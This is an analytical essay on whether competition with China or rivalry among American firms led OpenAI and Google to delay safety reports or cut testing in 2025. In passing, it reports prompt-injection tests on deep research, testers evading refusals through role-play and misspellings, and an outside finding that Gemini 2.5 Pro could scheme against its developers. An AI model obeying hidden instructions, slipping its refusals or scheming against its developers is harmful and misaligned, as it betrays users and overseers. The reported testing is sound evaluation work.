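# Did competition with China or rivalry among American companies weaken AI safety practice in 2025?

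## The two rivalries and how to tell their effects apart

American AI companies compete with one another for users, money, staff and prestige (the domestic rivalry). They also compete with Chinese companies to lead in the technology, as the American government does with China's (the China race). During 2025, several leading American developers released models without the safety reports they had promised, cut the time they gave testers, or rewrote policies that had committed them to particular safeguards. Executives and politicians often gave China as the reason for haste, but the same companies were also trying to beat each other to market. It matters which rivalry weakened safety practice, because an agreement with the Chinese government would do little to slow competition among American companies.

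### Who was competing, and what they had promised

A frontier developer builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The main American ones in 2025 were OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini, made by its Google DeepMind division), Anthropic (Claude), Meta (Llama) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). The best-known Chinese developers were DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou, and the e-commerce group Alibaba, followed by start-ups such as Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax. The Chinese companies mostly released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Most of the American companies kept their best models on their own servers and sold access.

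Chinese AI companies were not far behind American ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent within thirteen months, and DeepSeek's R1 model made the company famous outside China in January 2025. Firms in both countries also had the same goal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) names Meta and Alibaba among the established companies explicitly aiming at superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the brightest humans in every field. American executives therefore had reason to worry about Chinese competition, which is the minimum the China explanation requires, but this doesn't show whether the worry changed what they did.

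When a frontier developer releases a model, it usually publishes a safety report, also called a system card or model card. The report describes the tests the developer ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it built in. It is often the only information outsiders have about the testing. The American companies had promised to write such reports, first to their own government and then at an international summit.

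In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to have both their own staff and outsiders red-team major new models, which means deliberately trying to make a model fail or give dangerous help. They also agreed to publish a report for every significant release covered by the commitments, including the safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial tests.

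The commitments set no deadline for a report, so a company could publish weeks after a launch and still claim to have kept its word. The July version covered only models more powerful than any yet released, so a company whose model only matched its competitors' did not have to publish a report. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) recounts that when eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the point of comparison to the signatory's own best model so far. No one was responsible for checking that companies complied.

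Wang and colleagues scored sixteen signatories on thirty yes-or-no indicators, counting only what each company had made public by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. Patchy evidence of compliance was already normal before DeepSeek R1 and every launch of 2025, so a gap in 2025 is a sign of new pressure only if the company had done better before.

The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 went further and reached more companies. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI (which had not signed the White House text) and China's Zhipu. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable and explain what the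 company would do if it reached one. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived full text, contains the strongest promise, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. The signatories also reaffirmed public reporting on what their models can and cannot do. They promised to be transparent about how they carried out the other commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. A company that prefers to publish little can use that exception to justify doing so.

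MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025, together with the American companies Nvidia and Magic. Yet METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with a published framework as of December 2025, and none of them is Chinese. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed at all. The American developers had therefore made promises that their closest Chinese competitors had either never made or not carried out. This difference is much of what makes complaints about China persuasive, although it already existed when the American companies signed.

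### What counts as a lapse

A lapse is a documented case in which a developer tested less, disclosed less or protected less than it had promised or had done before. Each kind calls for different evidence. Showing that a company tested less requires its testing schedule or accounts from people who did the testing. Reduced disclosure is easier to show, because anyone can compare a model's launch date with the date of its report and see whether the report is thin, as critics said Meta's Llama 4 report was. A company has weakened its protections if it deletes one from its written policy or releases a model without one that the policy requires.

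A late safety report is a lapse in disclosure, but it doesn't show whether the company tested the model properly. Testing comes before a launch, while lawyers, editors or a last set of figures may delay the write-up. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the tests had taken place before the release and that the report was on its way. That may well be true, but nobody outside the company could check it, which is why a missing report is a lapse in its own right. A long report published on launch day doesn't show that testing was careful either, since it can describe tests that people rushed through in a week.

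### How a rival can weaken safety practice

The most familiar way competition can weaken safety practice is by rushing releases. When one company announces a breakthrough, others hurry out their own releases and, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), often cut planned safety evaluations short.

Direct evidence for this is scarce, so Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) modelled it as a game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They analysed the choices of 338 people playing in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The race ran for at least five rounds and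 then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

The researchers had expected a higher ceiling to make players more careful, but they found no significant difference between ceilings of 60 and 90 percent. A player's general taste for risk did not predict their choices either, but the opponent's last move did. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe (a logistic coefficient of about 0.6). Falling behind seemed to have a similar effect, but the evidence is weaker, because the result was significant in one version of the full model (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). These findings are exploratory, since the researchers looked for them after their planned hypotheses had failed, and the players were individuals with no investors or lawyers to answer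 to. The findings are still a good reason to ask, about any safety lapse, which competitor had just acted and whether the company was behind. The opponent in the game had no nationality, so the experiment does not favour either rivalry as the explanation.

A rival can also weaken a company's safeguards without moving any launch date, by changing what the company thinks those safeguards can achieve. Suppose a developer holds back a model because it could help a novice make a pathogen. If a competitor then publishes an open-weight model with the same ability and no protection, holding back no longer keeps that help from anyone who can download the competitor's model, but it still loses the developer customers. Some safety policies allow for this reasoning with a rival clause, which lets the company change its safeguards or delays because of what other developers do. Safeguards can also weaken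 because of what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine, the belief that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Someone who believes this would think that pausing only affects who owns the dangerous system, not whether it gets built.

Competition with China can also serve as an argument against regulation. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the claim that a nation must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, and finds that both companies and governments make it. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 specialists, also blames race dynamics for increased lobbying for deregulation. If such arguments keep binding rules from passing, fear of China weakens safety practice indirectly, even if it doesn't make companies work faster.

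*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that liability, coordination between companies and the commercial value of a reliable product can all offset competitive pressure. Anyone who blames competition therefore has to show that it had an effect in the particular case.

### Causes and justifications

A factor is a counterfactual cause of a lapse if, without it, the lapse would not have happened or would have been smaller. Suppose a company plans three weeks of testing, but a competitor launches and the company stops after one week. The launch is a counterfactual cause of the two lost weeks if the company would have used all three without it.

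Suppose two competitors launch on the same day, one in Hangzhou and one in San Francisco, and either launch alone would have made the company stop early. This is called overdetermination. The company would still have lost its two weeks if only one of the launches had been removed, so a simple counterfactual test implies that neither launch caused the loss, which cannot be right. The test does correctly show that a remedy removing only one competitor's launch would have changed nothing.

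A justification is a reason someone gives for a decision, whether or not it influenced the decision. Suppose a factory owner blames a new tax for closing a plant, but had leased a cheaper site before anyone proposed the tax. The tax is a justification but not the cause. An executive who tells senators that China leaves no time to wait may be doing the same thing or may be giving the real reason, and would use the same words either way.

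Both rivalries could have weakened safety practice. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, calls mutually exclusive explanations "exceedingly rare" in social science. The two rivalries may even work in sequence. A cheap Chinese model could push OpenAI to launch early, and OpenAI's launch could push Google. People at Google would then truthfully name OpenAI as the competitor, even though Google would not have acted as it did without the Chinese model.

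### Tests for a single case

Nobody can rerun 2025 without DeepSeek to see whether safety practice would have differed. Political scientists have the same problem with wars and revolutions, and one method they use is process tracing, which means searching within a single case for evidence that one explanation predicts and another does not. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera, in *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory*, sorts such evidence by the certainty and uniqueness of the prediction it tests. A prediction is certain to the degree that it must hold if the explanation is true, and unique to the degree that no other known explanation makes the same prediction.

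A hoop test uses a prediction that is certain but not unique. A murder suspect who was out of town on the day of the murder is innocent, but being in town doesn't prove guilt, because other people were there too. Failing a hoop test therefore rules out a proposed cause, while passing gives it only a little support. A smoking-gun test uses a prediction that is unique but not certain. Finding a suspect with a smoking gun in hand moments after the shot is close to proof of guilt, but a suspect found without one may still be guilty.

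Some evidence is both certain and unique, such as security camera film of a bank robber's face, but Van Evera warns that it is rare. Most of what investigators find is a "straw in the wind", which favors one explanation without settling the question. Collier (2011) writes in *Understanding Process Tracing* that straws can add up, and that the same clue can be a strong or weak test depending on what the investigator assumes. In Collier's Sherlock Holmes example, one suspect seems too timid to have shattered a man's skull. A reader convinced that timid men never kill savagely will rule him out, while a less confident reader will only have doubts. A company memo that names a rival is ambiguous in the same way. It is close to a smoking gun if its author set the launch date and had no audience to impress, but only a straw in the wind if its author was a chief executive trying to rouse the staff.

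The record may show that a company cut its testing after a rival's launch without showing that the launch caused the cut. Wang (2026), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, offers what the paper calls a partial solution: different causes typically leave different features in the outcome, so the outcome's details are evidence of its cause. By that reasoning, if DeepSeek or Gemini hurried an American launch, the product should resemble a response to that rival. A response to DeepSeek might have a low price or open weights.

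### What each rivalry predicts

| Evidence | If the China race drove the lapse | If domestic rivalry drove it |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule changes | The company brings a launch forward or ends testing early soon after a strong Chinese release, or on credible news of one | The change follows or anticipates an American competitor's launch, even in months with no notable Chinese release |
| Internal messages | The people who set the dates name DeepSeek, Alibaba or Chinese progress in general | They name Google, OpenAI or another American company, or the users and revenue they fear losing to it |
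| Differences between companies | Lapses appear at many American developers at about the same time, and are worst where Chinese products compete most directly | Lapses vary with a company's place in the American market, and are worst at companies that are falling behind or expect to |

The order of events can rule out some explanations for a schedule change. If a company decided to shorten its testing before anyone there knew of or expected a rival's release, that release did not cause the decision. If the decision came later, that is only weak evidence that the release caused it, because so many developers are at work that almost any date falls soon after a launch in one country or the other.

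Internal messages can be the strongest evidence of which rivalry influenced a decision, if the people who made the decision wrote them beforehand. Public remarks are weaker evidence because a speaker in Washington has a reason to mention China whatever happened inside the company. The absence of a revealing message is also weak evidence, since companies seldom publish their internal discussions.

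Comparing American companies further weakens the China explanation. They all faced competition from DeepSeek, so that pressure alone cannot explain why one published its safety report on time and another, in the same month, did not. The second may have been more exposed to Chinese products, so the comparison does not rule the explanation out. The comparison also has to account for what each company had promised. xAI signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones, so a missing report breaks fewer promises at xAI than at Google.

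Some lapses may have had little to do with either rivalry. Nolan and Kahn mention political change alongside the growing rivalry between large technology companies. The Trump administration had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI and signalled lighter regulation, so companies risked less by breaking a promise, whoever their competitors were. Habit may also explain some lapses. If a company was just as careless when competition was weaker, neither China nor an American competitor explains much.

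## OpenAI's releases after DeepSeek R1, January and February 2025

The strongest evidence that a Chinese release directly changed an American company's behaviour is OpenAI's response to DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised to launch products sooner because of R1. Within five days, OpenAI had released a small model called o3-mini, on 31 January, and a research tool called deep research, on 2 February. It published a safety report for o3-mini on launch day but did not publish one for deep research until 25 February.

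### DeepSeek R1 and Altman's reply

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the first widely used models of this kind, the o1 series, only the previous September. DeepSeek (2025) announced that R1 performed about as well as o1 in mathematics, coding and reasoning, and released the weights under a licence that lets anyone build and sell products with them.

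R1 was also far cheaper than o1. According to VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1* (2025), OpenAI charged software developers $15 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $60 per million of output. DeepSeek charged $0.55 and $2.19, about one twenty-seventh as much. Ordinary users could try R1 for free on DeepSeek's website.

Investors took a week to react. On Monday 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, a record one-day loss for any company on Wall Street, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 3.1 percent, as Carew, Cooper and Banerjee (2025) reported for Reuters in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. The selloff was mainly about chips and power stations, which investors feared the world would need fewer of if good models could be this cheap. OpenAI had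 a more immediate worry, since DeepSeek's app had by then overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store. (R1 also became an argument in lobbying over AI law.)

Altman replied in a post dated 28 January, which BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* (2025) reprints. He called R1 impressive for its price, said it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor" and promised that OpenAI would "pull up some releases."

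Altman's statement is unusually direct evidence because he had power over launch dates, named a rival and said that dates would move. But he was also writing for customers and investors the day after a market panic, when a promise of imminent products would have reassured them whatever the schedule was. He didn't say which releases he meant or how far they would move, and he added that OpenAI was mostly excited to carry on with its existing research plans. He didn't mention China, and he wrote about DeepSeek as he might have written about any company with a good product at a low price.

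### Whether OpenAI brought o3-mini forward

WIRED reported that OpenAI released o3-mini earlier than planned, while OpenAI said it had always aimed for the end of January. Altman's earlier statements support OpenAI's account. When OpenAI previewed the model in December 2024, he said it would launch around the end of January, according to Quartz. On 17 January he wrote that OpenAI had finalised a version and planned to ship it in "~a couple of weeks", in a post quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI will launch o3 mini in a couple of weeks* (2025). R1 appeared three days later, and o3-mini launched exactly two weeks after the post.

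WIRED may still have been right if OpenAI moved the release up by only a few days. Both of Altman's forecasts were loose enough to fit an internal date in early February, and BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?*, written in the last week of January, treated a launch that week or the next as equally consistent with the plan. A change of more than about a week is hard to reconcile with what Altman had already said in public.

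The December date doesn't completely rule out Chinese influence, because OpenAI could anticipate R1. *Reasoning Revealed* recounts that DeepSeek had already put a preview online that performed comparably to an early version of o1 on several benchmarks, and had said it would release R1 openly. In a live blog of OpenAI's December event, the programmer Simon Willison listed three reasoning models that had followed o1: DeepSeek's preview, QwQ from Alibaba's Qwen team, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. All three gave OpenAI reason to hurry its launch.

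DeepSeek's influence is easier to see in OpenAI's terms for o3-mini. On 23 January, three days after R1's release, Altman said that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini, their first reasoning model. On 26 January he promised Plus subscribers 100 queries a day, according to BGR, but OpenAI had raised the limit to 150 by the launch five days later (OpenAI, 2025). The price for developers was 93 percent below o1's, which The Decoder considered a likely response to DeepSeek. The comparison with o1 exaggerates the cut, because OpenAI designed o3-mini to be small and cheap. It still cost twice as much as R1.

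*o3-mini early days* (Mowshowitz, 2025) reports that OpenAI's staff held a question-and-answer session on Reddit around the time of the launch. They said they would soon show users a fuller version of the models' reasoning, and credited R1 with changing their minds. Altman also said there that OpenAI had been on the "wrong side of history" about open models, a subject the company returned to that summer. One would expect a response to R1 to include free access and visible reasoning, because R1 had both.

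### Safety testing of o3-mini

There is no sign that any of this reduced the safety work on o3-mini. In its safety report, dated 31 January, the day the model launched, OpenAI (2025) describes opening a nearly final version to outsiders on 4 January, more than two weeks before R1's release, through a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. Contestants tried to get the model to give illicit advice or produce extremist material. They succeeded in 3.6 percent of attempts on average, compared with 3.7 percent for the older o1-mini and 1.9 percent for o1.

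Seven biologists also spent a week asking a version of the model without safety training about biological threats, and ten experts on nuclear and radiological weapons held 123 conversations with a similar version. They initially rated eight of those conversations as high risk, but further expert reviews lowered all eight ratings.

OpenAI used the results to rate o3-mini under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks. At the time the framework covered four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI rated each one low, medium, high or critical, and could release a model only if it scored medium or below with its safeguards in place. It rated o3-mini medium overall and low for cybersecurity.

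The testing by outside researchers does look short. OpenAI had invited independent safety researchers to apply for early access, which OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* presents as an addition to its usual tests. Applications closed on 10 January, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI confirms new frontier models o3 and o3-mini*, and Altman announced a finalised version on 17 January, so a researcher who applied on the last day had at most a week to influence that version. DeepSeek released R1 after that week had ended, so R1 can't have shortened it.

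OpenAI also used the nearly final version for the red-teaming and for two persuasion tests with human subjects, and judged that the findings still applied to the version it launched. This was arguably a shortcut, but a modest one, because the two versions shared a base model and differed only in small later improvements. If OpenAI did move the launch up by a few days, it could have made time by shortening the last round of checks, but there is no published evidence that it did so.

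### Deep research and Google's earlier tool

Two days after o3-mini, on a Sunday night, OpenAI launched deep research, which spends five to thirty minutes researching a user's question on the web and writing a report with citations. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) explains that it ran on a version of o3, the full-size model that the company had previewed in December but not yet released. At first, only subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan could use it. Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month, would get it "in about a month".

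Altman had given no public date for this product, so there is no earlier forecast to compare with the launch. R1 could have affected when OpenAI released it, but can't have been the reason OpenAI built it. The company had assembled new training data, trained the model to browse and hired outside testers to attack it, and the thirteen days between R1's release and the launch were very little time for all that. At least one outside user had access by 31 January.

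The obvious precedent for OpenAI's deep research was an American product, Google's Deep Research. *OpenAI Does Deep Research, Google Goes to War, Alibaba Answers DeepSeek*, an issue of the newsletter The Batch, noted that Google had launched its similar tool in December 2024. Early users constantly compared the two. One of them, Kevin Bryan, described OpenAI's version as essentially Google's idea with multistep reasoning and, as far as Bryan knew, o3 underneath. It had little in common with R1, which was cheap and open, whereas deep research was slow, closed and so expensive to run that even Pro users got only 100 queries a month.

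Google's tool therefore explains the design of OpenAI's better than R1 does. It may also explain some of the hurry, since by February OpenAI had gone nearly two months without an equivalent. But R1 probably had some effect on the date. Five days earlier, Altman had promised to bring releases forward, and a Sunday-night launch straight after another launch is what one would expect from a company trying to regain attention. Mowshowitz (2025), reviewing OpenAI's tool in *We're in Deep Research*, had the impression that the company rushed it out because of R1, but called this "completely unstated and not at all confirmed".

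If OpenAI sped up its releases, it did so only for some products. In December Altman had said that the full o3 would follow shortly after o3-mini. In the Reddit session, when R1 was at the top of the download charts, OpenAI's forecast for the full o3 was "more than a few weeks, less than a few months". OpenAI did not rush to release o3, its most capable model, as a separate product, although Pro subscribers now had access to an early version of it through deep research.

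### The late safety report

OpenAI launched deep research without a safety report. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, regretted the lack of "even any brief discussion of red teaming", given how much more capable the tool was than earlier models. On 3 February OpenAI added a paragraph to its announcement, saying it had tested the underlying version of o3, rated it medium risk, and run further tests on the dangers of browsing. It also said it would publish a system card when it gave Plus users access. It published the card and opened access to Plus users on 25 February, 23 days after the launch. TechCrunch (2025) later cited the delay as one sign that leading developers had lowered their reporting standards.

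OpenAI did not regard this as breaking a promise. According to Mowshowitz, who asked the company, OpenAI says it tests every model before even a limited release but has to share the results only when the model reaches free users, Plus users or outside developers. He objected that anyone with $200 could buy access, so the release was not very limited where the worst risks were concerned. The objection is sound, because the price would hardly deter someone planning a serious crime.

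The White House commitments don't settle the dispute because they set no deadline for a report. But OpenAI had published o3-mini's report on launch day, so it fell short of its own recent standard for disclosure when it released a more capable system two days later without a report.

The *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which OpenAI eventually published, suggests that the testing itself was substantial. It describes work done before launch, including evaluations under the Preparedness Framework, internal reviews, and new protections for personal information that the tool might gather about people online. OpenAI also trained the model to resist prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a web page for the model to obey. In one of the harder tests, which used images as well as text, attackers made the model insert a random location into its answer 18.5 percent of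 the time without these protections and 2.6 percent of the time with them. Outside testers still got around some of the model's refusals with tricks such as role-playing and deliberate misspelling.

The system card is less clear about the order of events. OpenAI writes that its testing revealed ways to improve its methods, and that it used the time before the wider release for "further human probing and automated testing for select risks". It doesn't name those risks or separate the later results from the earlier ones. OpenAI may have been cautiously learning from a small release before a large one, or it may have sold the tool before it had finished testing it. The launch announcement is consistent with either interpretation, since OpenAI had already promised there "even more rigorous testing" in the weeks ahead.

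The delay mattered because deep research scored medium in all four areas, the highest score the framework allowed for release. It was also the first OpenAI model to reach medium in cybersecurity. Without web access, it solved 47 percent of professional-level hacking exercises, compared with 21 percent for o3-mini. With web access, it solved 70 percent, but OpenAI found that the improvement came mainly from looking up published solutions.

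Several biology tests indicated that OpenAI's models were close to giving novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. Reaching that point would have meant a high risk rating and no release without stronger safeguards. Willison (2025), in *Deep research System Card*, called the passage reporting these results "slightly unsettling". For 23 days, Pro customers had access to deep research while OpenAI held this information and the public knew only that the system's risk level was "medium".

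R1 could have caused the delay if it made OpenAI launch before the report was ready. But if OpenAI had always planned to start with Pro users and publish the report when Plus users got access, R1 would have moved both dates earlier and left the gap unchanged. The tool was expensive to run, which was reason enough to start with the customers who paid most. OpenAI's reporting had also drawn complaints before R1 came out. According to TechCrunch, critics faulted the company in December 2024 for a safety report that gave benchmark results for a different version of the model than the one it released.

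However, OpenAI's launch announcement promised wider access in about a month but did not mention a system card. If the company had already decided to publish one, it could have added a sentence saying so, as it did the next day. The omission looks more like a result of haste than of policy, and R1 and Google's two-month lead are both plausible reasons for the haste. The case that R1 also led OpenAI to test less is much weaker, because OpenAI describes extensive work before the launch and no one involved has publicly described tests that the company dropped or shortened.

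## Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card

Google took almost as long to report on Gemini 2.5 Pro as OpenAI had taken with deep research. It released the model on 25 March 2025 and published a first model card 22 days later, on 16 April. It gave no results on the most serious dangers until 28 April. The evidence of Chinese influence is weaker here than in OpenAI's case. Nobody at Google publicly promised to hurry because of DeepSeek, and Google had launched models without cards before R1 came out.

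### What Google published, and when

Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model, like OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, and Google announced that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (16 April 2025) is seven pages long and mostly describes what the model can do. The safety section lists the kinds of tests Google ran but gives results for only five automated ones, each as a change from the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, the new model's rate of breaking Google's content rules in text conversations was 3.6 percentage points lower. Google named the main safety limitations as refusing harmless requests and sounding "preachy". It gave no results on whether the model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, but said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon".

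Google supplied those results on 28 April in a 17-page document, according to TIME. A revision of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* dated 9 May contains them and a few tests of a newer version of the model. Google had followed its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. For each kind of danger, the framework sets a critical capability level, at which a model might cause severe harm unless Google adds protections, and an alert threshold well below it. If a model stays under that threshold, Google assumes that no model it builds before the next round of tests will reach the critical level.

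Gemini 2.5 Pro reached no critical level, but it reached the alert threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks. A model reaches the critical level in that area when it cuts the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. The March version solved 6 of 8 easy hacking challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of the 12 that Google considered as hard as an experienced professional's work. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months, so it planned to test more often and sped up its work on protections. On biological, radiological and nuclear topics, the model often gave more detailed and accurate answers than its predecessors, but it did not consistently get users through the hardest steps. The model was available to the public for nearly five weeks before Google published these findings.

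A finished version became generally available on 17 June, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Google's *Gemini 2.5*, a technical report from the same month, gave the company's first detailed account of testing by outsiders. One group found that the model was about as capable of scheming against its developers as other companies' models were. Another had experts pose as attackers planning a chemical or biological attack, and judged the model's instructions too general to help them. Google did not name the groups, which tested a version dated 6 May, six weeks after the first release, but not the finished one. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a dated list, shows that the latest card for Gemini 2.5 Pro is from 27 June, 94 days after the first release.

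### Whether Google had finished testing

Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the first card "meager". He offered two possible explanations, reported by Kahn and Nolan (2025) in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Google might have launched the model before finishing its safety tests, and might still have been running them in mid-April. Or it might have finished them but withheld the results until every Google user had the model. Launching before the tests were finished would be a much more serious lapse.

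Google's statements leave that possibility open for the most dangerous capabilities. On 2 April a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the tests before release had included "development evaluations" and "assurance evaluations". Google uses the second term for checks by staff outside the team that built the model, on matters such as its content rules. The spokesperson did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework. Google listed the framework's tests among those "held prior to release" in the card of 16 April, but dropped those words in the revision of 9 May and moved the tests to a separate section. There it wrote that its evaluations of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level.

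This would have let Google launch Gemini 2.5 Pro before testing it for dangerous capabilities, without breaking its own policy. Because the alert thresholds leave a margin, one model's results can cover its successors until the next scheduled tests, unless there is an exceptional jump in ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been such a jump. Google said in the June report that it ran the full set of tests because the model "showed marked improvements across the board", and the results crossed an alert threshold. The rewording in May may have been just tidying, and Google has not published the dates of the tests. But Google's assurance that it tested the model before launch is firm only for ordinary matters such as content rules.

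### The "experimental" label

Google said it had not published a card because the model was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said on 3 April that Google releases such models in a limited way, collects feedback, improves them, and publishes a card when they go into production. Doshi added that Google had already run the safety tests.

One argument for delaying a full report on the March version is that it would soon have been out of date, since Google replaced that version within six weeks and revised the model again in June. Another is that requiring complete results on launch day could make staff rush the tests. But people who used the model in March or April were using the March version, and a report on a later version would have reached them too late.

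Google also released the model widely. Days before Doshi's interview, it had given the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions according to TIME, writing on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". OpenAI had at least limited deep research to customers paying $200 a month while it had no safety report. Google's labels for Gemini 2.5 Pro had little to do with how many people could use it. By mid-April the company was calling the model a "preview" and offering it widely to American college students, and in May it went back to calling the March version "experimental".

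Google had not kept to its own distinction between experimental and other models before. *Google Gemini's Frenzied AI Releases Seem to Sideline AI Safety Reports* (2025) pointed out in early April that Gemini 2.0 Flash had no model card, although Google no longer classed it as experimental. The most recent model with a card was Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google published a card for 2.0 Flash by 15 April, within two weeks of the press coverage. It never listed one for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which was "released as an experimental model only", according to a footnote to the list. Under the exemption for experimental models, a model can therefore go without a card for its whole life. Google's competitors had no such rule, according to Gülen (2025) in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*.

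### The British lawmakers' letter

On 29 August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK. Its signatories included the former defence secretary Des Browne. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the division's chief executive and now signed by 63 parliamentarians, rejects the defence that the release was "experimental". It argues that a system anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense." The signatories asked Google to define deployment as public access, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to disclose which governments and other outsiders test each model, and when.

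Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was worried about other companies too and had chosen Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The group's letter is a little unfair about what Google had published. It mentions only a "minimal" model card with no substantive detail about outside testing, although the June report has three pages on the subject.

The complaint about government involvement was stronger. Google had promised in Seoul to explain how, if at all, governments were involved in assessing its models. In the June report, it said its outside testers included "civil society and commercial organizations" but did not say whether any government had taken part.

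Google replied that it was keeping its promises. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports a spokesperson's statement that the company's models undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government body that tests advanced models. Google also named three private testers to TIME: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it acknowledged that it had given the model to the institute only after the release on 25 March. The reply was accurate but did not answer the objection, since the institute's findings could not have affected the decision to launch.

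### Sergey Brin's memo and the rivals behind the hurry

Google's critics blamed competition between companies. Kahn and Nolan reported that Bankston described a "race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency" among companies rushing to release their models. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be first and dominant was "more prevalent than it used to be". Neither mentioned China in these remarks, but both were judging Google from outside.

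The best evidence from inside Google is a memo that co-founder Sergey Brin sent to the Gemini team on 26 February, four weeks before the launch. "Competition has accelerated immensely, and the final race to AGI is afoot," Brin wrote. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as humans. Brin thought Google could win but would have to "turbocharge" its efforts. He recommended coming into the office every weekday and called 60 hours a week "the sweet spot of productivity", according to Ma (2025), in *Sergey Brin told Google's AI staff that working 60 hours a week*. The Verge adds that he asked for simpler solutions and faster work, and complained that Google's products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds", where a punt is an answer that dodges the question. He wrote that Google had to "trust our users" and "can't keep building nanny products".

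The published passages of the memo do not name a rival company or country, but journalists linked it to OpenAI. Li (2025), in *Sergey Brin says 'final race to A.G.I. is afoot'*, presented the memo alongside Altman's statement that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and Ma traced Brin's return to daily work at Google to the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Brin's later remarks support this reading. In December 2025 he said that Google had been "too scared" to release chatbots because they "say dumb things", whereas "OpenAI ran with it", as quoted in Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*. This is close to the memo's complaint about nanny products, and the competitor he named was American. Still, DeepSeek had released R1 only five weeks before he wrote the memo, and a reader on the Gemini team could easily have taken "competition" to include DeepSeek.

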